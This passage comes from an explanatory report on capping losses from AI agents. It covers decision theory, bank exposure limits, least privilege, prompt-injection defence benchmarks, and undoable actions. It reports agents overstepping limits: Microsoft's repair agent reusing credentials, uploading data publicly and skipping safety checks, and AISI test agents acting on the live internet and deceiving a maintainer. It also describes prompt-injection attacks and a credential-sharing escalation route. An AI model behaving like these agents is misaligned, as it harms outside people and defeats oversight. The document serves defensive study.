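| Agent with a $2,000 daily cap | +$1,500 | −$500 | $500 |
| Agent without a daily cap | +$2,000 | −$198,000 | $198,000 |

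The worst-case rule rejects both agents, since deploying no agent is the only option that can't lose money. Minimax regret selects the agent with the cap.

The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that it gives up too much expected profit. If these are the only two possible kinds of day, the capped agent makes money on average unless everything goes wrong on more than 75 percent of days. The worst-case rule would reject the agent even if such a day came only once in a million years.

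Minimax regret is less extreme, but adding an option that nobody intends to choose can change which of the other options it favors. Suppose the cap were $3,300 and the savings were still $1,500, so that the capped agent would lose $1,800 on a bad day. If the only alternative is to have no agent, the largest regrets are $1,800 with the agent and $1,500 without it, so the rule favors having no agent. If an agent without a daily cap is also an option, the regret from having no agent on a good day rises to $2,000. The rule then favors the capped agent, whose largest regret is still $1,800.

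Both rules also require a finite worst case. In Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model, losses can arrive in sudden jumps, and the planner prepares for the most damaging errors in its own probabilities. The planner's problem has a finite solution only because prevention cuts off the largest jumps. A deployer who distrusts the probabilities therefore needs a limit on losses before a worst-case calculation can help.

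### Losses with no upper limit

Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it ten times less likely. There is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds $1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, even though there is about an 89 percent chance of losing nothing. With a cap of $1 million, the expected loss is only $6.11. Raising the cap to $1 billion adds $3, so even a very loose cap keeps the expected loss small.

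In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that catastrophes can have this structure because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes. His argument also applies outside climate change.

Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If C is consumption, the value of an extra unit is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

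Weitzman sets today's consumption to 1 and writes future growth as y = ln C. In his main example, y follows a normal distribution, but people have to estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a Student's t distribution. It looks almost the same as a normal distribution in the middle, but it has a fat tail, so probability shrinks much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

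As y becomes more negative, the probability shrinks like a power of y, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, as e^(−ηy). However many observations there are, the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which depends on the value people place on reducing the risk of death or of the end of civilisation. If that value is about 100 times annual consumption, and η = 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1 percent. His dismal theorem states that, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of a future unit of consumption grows without limit as that value increases, so the answer depends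 on a number that nobody knows well.

Weitzman allows only one legitimate way to avoid the fat-tail problem, "strong a priori knowledge that restrains the extent of total damages". If an uncertain event can affect only a small part of what a person or society owns, the fat tail matters much less. A cap on losses works for the same reason. Weitzman also asks whether a precautionary principle based on his theorem would freeze all progress if people took it too literally.

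Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's theorem needs two strong assumptions. The uncertain quantity must have no upper limit, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds the second assumption unrealistic. Someone with the preferences Weitzman assumes would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth, however small the probability, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000.

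Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In his simpler version, the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value is finite if k + 1 is greater than η, so with η = 2, any k above 1 gives a finite answer. This version is milder than Weitzman's because it puts the fat tail on consumption itself instead of on its logarithm, but it shows how much the result depends on the details of the model.

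Nordhaus then looked at historical collapses in consumption in two databases and found that the tails were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Weitzman's point was that we can't learn much from past data about events more extreme than any in the data. Nordhaus did not dismiss the problem, though, and concluded in the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

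Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree about whether climate losses have a meaningful upper limit and what happens if they do not. The retailer can avoid that dispute over refund losses by building a limit into its payment system. For some harms from AI, such as help with making a pathogen, there may be no way to impose such a limit, in which case Weitzman's problem remains.

### Repeated risks of ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues take the case for precaution further in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They focus on ruin, a loss from which recovery is impossible. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that returns a 10 percent profit with probability 0.99 and loses the whole stake with probability 0.01. The expected profit is 8.9 percent a round, so a gambler who maximizes expected value would take the bet every time. But the chance of surviving 500 rounds is 0.99^500,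 or about 0.7 percent.

If a cap limits the gambler's stake to a tenth of their wealth each time, a win adds 1 percent and a loss takes away 10 percent. After 495 wins and five losses, they have about 81 times their original wealth. Even if the true chance of losing is 5 percent instead of the estimated 1 percent, a typical run has 25 losses and leaves them with about eight times their original wealth. Staking everything each time would almost certainly have ruined them.

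Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis suits harms that stay local, but that risks of ruin to a whole system call for precaution. They argue that genetically modified crops belong in the second group because the harm could spread. On this view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be used for an activity if a cap keeps every loss well short of ruin.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already objected to precautionary principles in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions have risks of their own. Banning a crop might increase hunger, for example, so a principle applied consistently could forbid both the crop and the ban. Applying the principle only to ruin weakens this objection but raises the problem of Nordhaus's asteroid again. Without some minimum probability, any imaginable route to ruin could justify unlimited spending.

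The conclusion that repeated risks lead to near-certain ruin also depends on the odds staying roughly the same. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance never exceeds 1 in 500. I think the argument is strongest where nobody expects the risk to fall and the activity will continue for a long time.

### What banks learned from using both

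Banking regulators have used estimates of risk and limits on exposure side by side. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* standard limits a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, to 25 percent of its core (Tier 1) capital, however safe the borrower seems. For lending between the largest global banks, the limit is 15 percent. A bank with $40 billion of core capital can therefore have at most $10 billion of exposure to one ordinary company.

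The Basel Committee introduced its cap on a bank's exposure to any single borrower as a backstop, because its risk-based capital rules assume that a bank's loans are divided among infinitely many small borrowers. That model is misspecified for a bank with a very large borrower. The bank could know every borrower's exact chance of default and still fail if the large one defaulted.

The standard's rules closely match the conditions for a cap. The standard treats two borrowers as one if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other, for instance because one gets at least half its income from the other. By the same reasoning, a company with five agents built on one model should add their exposures together. But the standard exempts governments, so a bank can lend a government more than the bank's entire core capital without breaching the limit.

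The limit also doesn't cap a bank's total losses. The Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* notes that four separate failures at 25 percent each would use up all the core capital, and that the limit ignores losses on the bank's other loans, which may well occur at the same time. Supervisors also find the standard difficult to enforce, and practice varies widely between countries, according to the BIS, the international organisation that hosts the Basel Committee.

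The leverage ratio is another limit that ignores estimates of risk. As Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain on the Bank of England's staff blog, it is a bank's capital divided by its assets, whereas the risk-weighted ratio requires more capital for riskier activities. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 4 percent. If its models give the assets an average risk weight of 25 percent, the assets count as $25 billion and the risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 16 percent. If the assets are twice as risky as the models estimate, the risk-weighted ratio should have been 8 percent, but the leverage ratio is still 4 percent.

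In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested whether banks' risk-weighted ratios or their leverage ratios had been more informative before the 2007–08 financial crisis. They examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1 percent level.

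The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 mostly small, regional US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio was significant at the 1 percent level, but the leverage ratio was not significant even at the 10 percent level. Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. Estimates of risk may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to model. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal.

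To find out how much data a complex model needs, they also generated artificial asset prices from a known process and fitted models of different complexity to them. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model made better forecasts than the model with the correct structure, because the correct one had more parameters to estimate. The correct model needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to do better. In AI, even a good model of risk may also have too little data behind it, but these figures apply only to the artificial prices.

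Later studies mostly support the distinction between large and small banks. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both it and the risk-weighted ratio mattered for smaller ones. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman et al., 2021) found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted failures among large banks better than more complex ones. In its simulations, simple methods were more likely to do better when data were scarce and tails were fat. But *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor under some conditions.

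These comparisons have two weaknesses as evidence for caps. The failures come from a single crisis, so the 37 failed banks provide far fewer than 37 independent observations. And a ratio that predicts failure well may work less well as a rule, because banks will respond to it. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, studied this response in a theoretical model and in data on EU banks. They found that a leverage limit led banks to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital should more than offset it.

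Regulators kept both ratios. I think using both is the right lesson to draw, because each covers a weakness of the other. The leverage ratio still works when the risk weights are wrong, and the risk weights discourage a bank from holding only the riskiest assets within its size limit.

### Choosing the worst accident at a chemical plant

European countries have long disagreed about how far homes should be from dangerous chemical plants. EU law requires appropriate distances but does not prescribe how to calculate them. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (Christou, Gyenes and Struckl, 2011) describes several methods, including one based on consequences and one based on risk.

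France used the consequence-based method until 2003. Planners worked out how far the effects of the worst credible accident at an industrial plant would reach and drew two zones around the plant. They allowed no urban development in the inner zone, where people could die. In the outer zone, where people could suffer irreversible harm, they ruled out dense or especially vulnerable populations. The reasoning was that protection against the worst accident would also be enough for any smaller one. The Netherlands and the UK instead combine the consequences of many possible accidents with their probabilities. For a new plant, the Dutch limit on a nearby resident's risk of death is one in a million per year.

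The consequence-based method doesn't require planners to calculate how often accidents happen, but they still have to decide which accident is the worst credible one. According to Christou and colleagues, they do this using expert judgement, past accidents and qualitative information about hazards, and leave out scenarios they consider extremely unlikely. The choice of scenario therefore still depends on a judgement about probability, usually without a number. Planners can hardly avoid leaving some scenarios out, because planning for every extremely unlikely event could block all development near the plants.

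The risk-based method also gives companies a reason to invest in safety. If a company installs equipment that makes an accident less likely, the calculated risk falls and planners can relax the restrictions. Under a method that considers only consequences, the restrictions would stay the same. France replaced its method with one that considers probability, although it uses broad probability classes instead of exact values.

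An experiment shows how much the choice of scenario and the calculations matter. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, reported what happened when seven teams from different European countries analysed the same ammonia storage plant. For some accidents, their estimates of frequency differed by a factor of about 10,000. That supports the case for planning by consequences, but the estimates of consequences also differed enormously:

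| Boundary around the plant | Shortest estimate | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal effects if a ship's tank ruptures (worst scenario) | 65 m | 10,000 m |
| Lethal effects if a pressurised tank ruptures (second worst) | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per year | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Risk of death of 1 in a million per year | 820 m | 1,676 m |

Not every team produced a comparable figure for every boundary. The range for the ship's tank was extreme partly because experts disagreed about how liquid ammonia behaves when it spills onto water. Even without this case, ignoring probability did not make the boundary more certain, since the longest estimate for the pressurised tank was almost seven times the shortest, while estimates for the one-in-a-million boundary differed only by a factor of two. The choice of scenario also mattered, as the average lethal distance was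 about 4,700 metres for the ship's tank and 1,500 metres for the pressurised one.

The lethal distance is a prediction about how a gas cloud will behave, so it can be wrong for the same kinds of reasons as a probability estimate. But a ruptured tank could not release more ammonia than it held, whatever caused the rupture. Each of the plant's ten pressurised tanks held at most 100 tonnes, so the limit for all of them together was 1,000 tonnes.

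The retailer can set a firm limit on how many customer files the agent can open in a day, but it can only estimate the cost of disclosing each file, so a cap in dollars would be only as reliable as that estimate. Someone also has to decide whether the worst case is a day of wrongful refunds or the disclosure of every file the agent can reach.

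## Limiting what the system can reach

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. A program that prints invoices should be able to read invoices and nothing else, so a bug in it cannot change anyone's bank details.

Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. To apply the principle, a deployer lists the assets at risk and the agent's affordances, traces what each permission leads to, removes whatever the task does not need, and enforces the remaining limits with software outside the model.

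### Acting on what surrounds the system

Stix and colleagues argue that deployers should concentrate on these external factors because too little is known about the internal ones. The internal factors are capabilities (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use). Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, and about what they consist of. For example, some think a system must be able to copy itself before it poses a risk of spreading autonomously, and others do not. Researchers also do not know how strong a capability must be to be dangerous, or how to account for capabilities that are dangerous only in combination.

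Their framework therefore acts on deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where the system is used and what it is used for. An AI system that transcribes old documents for a military archive carries much less risk than one that helps select targets, although the military uses both. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before people have time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

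For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it, then uses permissions to restrict it. Stix and colleagues also want deployers to consider whether a more advanced system could manipulate a user into granting it more access.

In the longer term, they expect competition to push deployers to loosen restrictions, because restrictions make a system less useful. They also expect that more capable systems may find ways around the restrictions. They recommend reviewing the restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

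### Listing assets and affordances

The refund agent's assets include the money in the refund account, the customer files and the order records. If the agent can use the internet, they also include other people's systems.

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compares such inventories on 16 kinds of information that matter for agents. The ordinary kind covers one, and two versions designed for AI cover 1.5 and 2. The paper's own format covers 14, which is unsurprising because the same researchers chose the criteria. The older formats have no proper fields for tool permissions, the scope of credentials or the ability to act on outside systems, so a retailer could have a complete inventory of its software and still not know that its agent can send email.

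The list should separate tools that read from tools that act. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, points out that an agent can follow a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for doing so. Tools that read still matter because the messages or web pages they read can contain the malicious instruction.

### Reach on paper and stressed reach

The next step is to trace where each permission leads, including through connected services. Stressed reach follows the way banks count undrawn credit, for which the formula is:

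Exposure at default = amount drawn + conversion factor × amount undrawn

If a customer has drawn $4,000 of a $10,000 credit line and the conversion factor is 50 percent, the exposure is $4,000 + 0.5 × $6,000 = $7,000.

Nagaraj and Lee call the equivalent for agents a capability conversion factor. It is highest during an attack, when the other factors in the expected-harm formula also worsen. In their simulation, an attack multiplies reach by 2.5, cuts recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and raises the hazard rate. Multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. Attacks occur in only 3 percent of sessions but make up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why relying on average reach can mislead.

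The safest conversion factor for an exposure limit is 100 percent, because the limit has to hold even when an attacker uses everything available. A factor of 50 percent describes what happens on average.

Suppose the retailer has a second agent that writes weekly sales reports. Its database tool accepts only read queries, so the agent cannot change anything through it. The agent can also run short programs to draw charts. The database tool logs in with the same account as a nightly job that pays refunds, so that account has write access. The chart programs can read the configuration file that contains the account's password.

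A chart program could therefore read the password, log in to the database directly and add entries to the refund queue. The nightly job would pay them, up to its own limit of $40,000. None of the agent's listed permissions allows it to write to the database, but together they do:

| What the reporting agent can do | On paper | Through the shared account | With its own read-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
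| Read customer records | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Change customer records | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Trigger refunds per night | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |

The $10,000 daily cap on the refund agent does not limit these payments, because they go through a different system. Giving the reporting agent its own read-only account prevents it from making these payments this way, even if it finds the new account's password, as long as the file no longer contains the old one. The agent can still read 50,000 customer records. If the reports need only sales totals, the retailer should remove that access too.

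The nightly job in this example is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents by treating every tool an agent can see as authority it holds. An agent should therefore see a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and someone has authorised its use.

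Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent can read customer files, another can send email, and the two can exchange messages, then together they can disclose the files. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a company's departments before deployment, because reviewing each agent separately would miss them.

*Bounded Agents* proves that when one agent delegates work to another, the maximal blast radius cannot grow along the chain, provided that each agent passes on no more than its own scope and remaining budget. The proof does not cover authority that an agent gets from outside the chain, for example by finding a shared password.

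### Removing what the task does not need

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest using an AI system's mistakes to decide which permissions to remove. The deployer first tests the system on questions that resemble its intended work. For each wrong answer, the deployer then lists the affordances and permissions that the system would need to act on it, and removes those that the correct answer does not need:

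Permissions to remove = permissions needed for wrong answers − permissions needed for the correct answer

In one example, an intelligence agency's AI system receives notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking, and an analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The system should propose markings for a human to check and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. It would be wrong to mark all these lines top secret, mark them all unclassified, or use them unmarked in the summary.

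Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the system might have and remove two. The system can no longer write its proposed markings into the notes or use unmarked lines in a summary. This blocks all three wrong answers, but the system can still propose markings and summarise marked lines.

The method lets a deployer act on a mistake without knowing why the system made it. But Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that it shares the weaknesses of benchmarks, including scenarios that are left out and models that recognise when they are being tested. A deployer could reduce the second problem by working back from every wrong option, whether or not the system chose it.

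Removing permissions does not help if the right and wrong actions need the same permission. The refund agent uses the same payment tool to pay an honest customer and a fraudster, so the limit has to apply to the details of the call, such as the recipient and the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege at five levels: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives.

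Deployers can also find unnecessary permissions by switching tools off and observing whether tasks still succeed. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that does this, then trains a model to predict which tools each kind of task needs. The method cut the permissions per role by 78.3 percent and the blast radius from 100 percent to 15.9 percent. The agents completed 78.2 percent of their tasks under these restrictions.

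### What narrower permissions prevent and what they cost

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) shows what can happen if a deployer relies on the model's restraint. The researchers tested agents against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. They ran 500 attacks on each model with the agent choosing one step at a time, and another 500 with it planning the whole task first. In the step-by-step mode, more than 90 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Planning first helped most of the models. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, which the researchers attribute to their skill at following complex instructions.

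*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence by proposing actions to it directly and recording which ones it would allow. The usual test counts how many attacks succeed, but an attack can fail because the agent ignored it, even if the defence would have let it through. The paper uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work.

In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The attack uses the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker, so a rule that only lists permitted tools allows both. Across the benchmark, permitting only the tools each task needed still left 99 of 609 attacks open. Specifying the exact details of each permitted call left one open. However, Sharma and colleagues took these exact rules from the benchmark's answer key, so no deployer could write them.

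They also tested five defences that do not have the answer key. All of them use an AI model, either to write the rules or to judge each call:

| Defence, using Claude Sonnet 5 | How it decides | Attacks it would allow | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Writes rules for each task and updates them | 34 of 609 | 0.0 points |
| Permission Assistant | Judges each call against the user's request | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
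| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| AC4A | Writes one policy at the start | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Judges each call | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |

Blocking more work did not reliably stop more attacks. AC4A reduced task completion the most but would have allowed more attacks than Progent, which did not reduce it at all. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 behind the defence, AC4A's reduction in task completion grew to 46.4 points, while the number of attacks it would have allowed stayed at 46.

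Software can also enforce rules that people write in advance. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The agent requests permission for each call, and the checkpoint issues a signed, short-lived token if the call satisfies the policy. The model cannot issue tokens itself. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one payment. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the checkpoint refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read.

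Suresh and Gao ran 949 attacks on AgentDojo and 1,054 on a second benchmark, InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |

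Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only at changing the agent's written answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. In the others, the checkpoint worked as designed, but its policy had gaps, such as a recipient field that nobody had marked as sensitive.

Despite the zeros for GPT-5.4, an attack could still succeed. Under the rule of three, 949 failed attacks in a row give an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the success rate, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. A real attacker could study the policy and look for a field that its writers forgot.

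How many tasks an agent completes under a defence also depends on who or what writes the rules. In Suresh and Gao's own test of Progent, GPT-4o wrote the rules, and the agent's completion rate on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks was about 13 percentage points lower than without a defence. Sharma and colleagues found no drop on the same 97 tasks when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules. The two tests also used different agents, so the better rules may not explain the whole difference, but a deployer should probably test a defence with its own models before concluding that it lowers task completion too much.

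### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. After a year of running it, Microsoft engineers described their design in Mehta and Agarwal's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They had rebuilt it after four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

- When the agent's access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code. It got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials.
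- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

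The first failure was possible because the agent could read the software that controlled it. Microsoft now runs the agent's tools, and any code the agent writes, in a small virtual machine separate from that software. The virtual machine's outgoing connections are blocked by default, so if the agent tried to upload a screenshot, the request would not get through.

The virtual machine never holds a real credential. Tools receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the machine exchanges it for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works for one call, one destination and one operation, so a placeholder for sending code to one repository can't be used for another. This does not protect passwords that turn up in ordinary data, as in the third failure, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes them before the data reaches the model.

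The fourth failure was different because the agent had permission to shut the machine down. Narrower credentials would not have prevented it, and the damage would depend on whether someone could restart the machine. Microsoft now lets the agent read without approval, requires a person's approval before it changes anything, and does not let it delete. The engineers are also building a separate check that rates each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is.

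When several people share the agent, its permissions depend on who is asking. A user who can only view a system must not be able to change it by asking the agent to do so.

The agent's reach can still grow in several ways. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the agent lacks permission for an operation, it can ask a user to approve the operation and then use that user's credentials. An administrator who approves requests carelessly could therefore let the agent do anything the administrator can, one operation at a time. The documentation also describes an autonomous mode in which the agent performs write operations under its own identity without waiting for approval. Before the August article, Microsoft's setup guide gave "unrestricted" as the default network mode, so customers who wanted tighter limits had to select them.

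Flaws in shared services can also increase exposure. In April 2026, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded that the gateway serving the agent checked whether a login token was valid, but not whether its owner belonged to the right organisation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026) describes how outsiders could watch another customer's commands, conversations and credentials. A customer who had carefully restricted the agent's permissions would still have been exposed. Microsoft's engineers also found that the agent could carry out a blocked action through another route that skipped the check meant to block it.

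### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test's scope.

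| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

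The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them access. It did this partly so that they could download tools and partly to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought these choices made the attacks "entirely unsurprising" and was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the network.

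AISI's virtual machines limited its own exposure by separating the agents from the rest of its systems, and no agent tried to get past the virtual machines. But the virtual machines did not protect anyone on the internet. An asset list that covered only AISI's systems would have missed the people the agents could contact.

The agents also had more access than downloading tools required. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because an agent could use a site like GitHub both to download tools and to contact their maintainers. AISI would have needed to allow downloads but block posting, which is the same problem as allowing a payment tool but restricting whom it can pay.

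Several other factors contributed. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had not forbidden the agents to use the internet in this way or deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary before. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

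The figures do not give a reliable rate for such behaviour. Mythos 5 showed it in nine of 43 runs, about 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on the internet. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring the test itself might have caught the activity sooner, but AISI had no system for doing so.

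AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The same problem can arise whenever a deployer replaces the model behind an agent. A new model with the same permissions will have a larger stressed reach if it can exploit connections that the old one could not.

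## Requiring that actions can be undone

An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse them, as when Microsoft's repair agent shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. A deployer can limit the severity of such mistakes by letting the agent act alone only when someone can undo the result.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible harm

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) classify an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world. Reading a file changes nothing, so it needs no undoing. An action is reversible if another action can restore exactly the earlier state, as when a newly created file is deleted. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further step leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a booking for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email. It is irreversible if no such step exists or the step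 would be too burdensome, as with settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data.

A better model may make fewer mistakes, but Zhai and colleagues point out that it can't make a given mistake easier to undo. That depends on the tools. A company can make mistakes easier to undo by adding a cancel function to its booking system, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

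- The full earlier state is on record, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever has to undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the refund agent overwrites a customer's address. A log containing the old address meets the first condition. If only a database administrator can edit the record, the agent cannot restore the old address on its own. If the warehouse has already sent a parcel to the wrong address, correcting the record will not bring the parcel back.

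Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested rule:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step with a bounded cost | Ask first, or use a pre-approved budget |
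| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

The classes do not measure the size of the harm. A $200 refund that the retailer can never recover and a leak of every customer file would both be R4. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not intend the classes to replace limits on severity. It may be reasonable for the retailer to let the agent make small irreversible payments under a daily cap, even though the suggested rule would forbid them.

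### Saving the old state

The simplest way to make a change reversible is to save a copy first. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which software saves the state before any destructive action. This software runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, so a compromised agent cannot simply switch the copying off.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combine saved states with a rule for when to go back to them. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Each attempted repair has four steps:

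1. The system records the current state.
2. One agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. The system calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

In one example, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Between repairs, the severity cannot exceed its starting level, however badly the agent plans. This guarantee does not require an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. However, it does not cover the repair itself, so customers may have worse service until the undo is complete.

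The guarantee assumes that every undo is exact. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it cannot undo, or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when an action affects outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The guarantee also covers only harm that the severity score measures. If an agent corrupted records that no alert monitors, the score would not rise and the change would stay.

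The ability to undo actions can make an agent more useful as well as safer. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, partly because it could undo a failed repair and try another.

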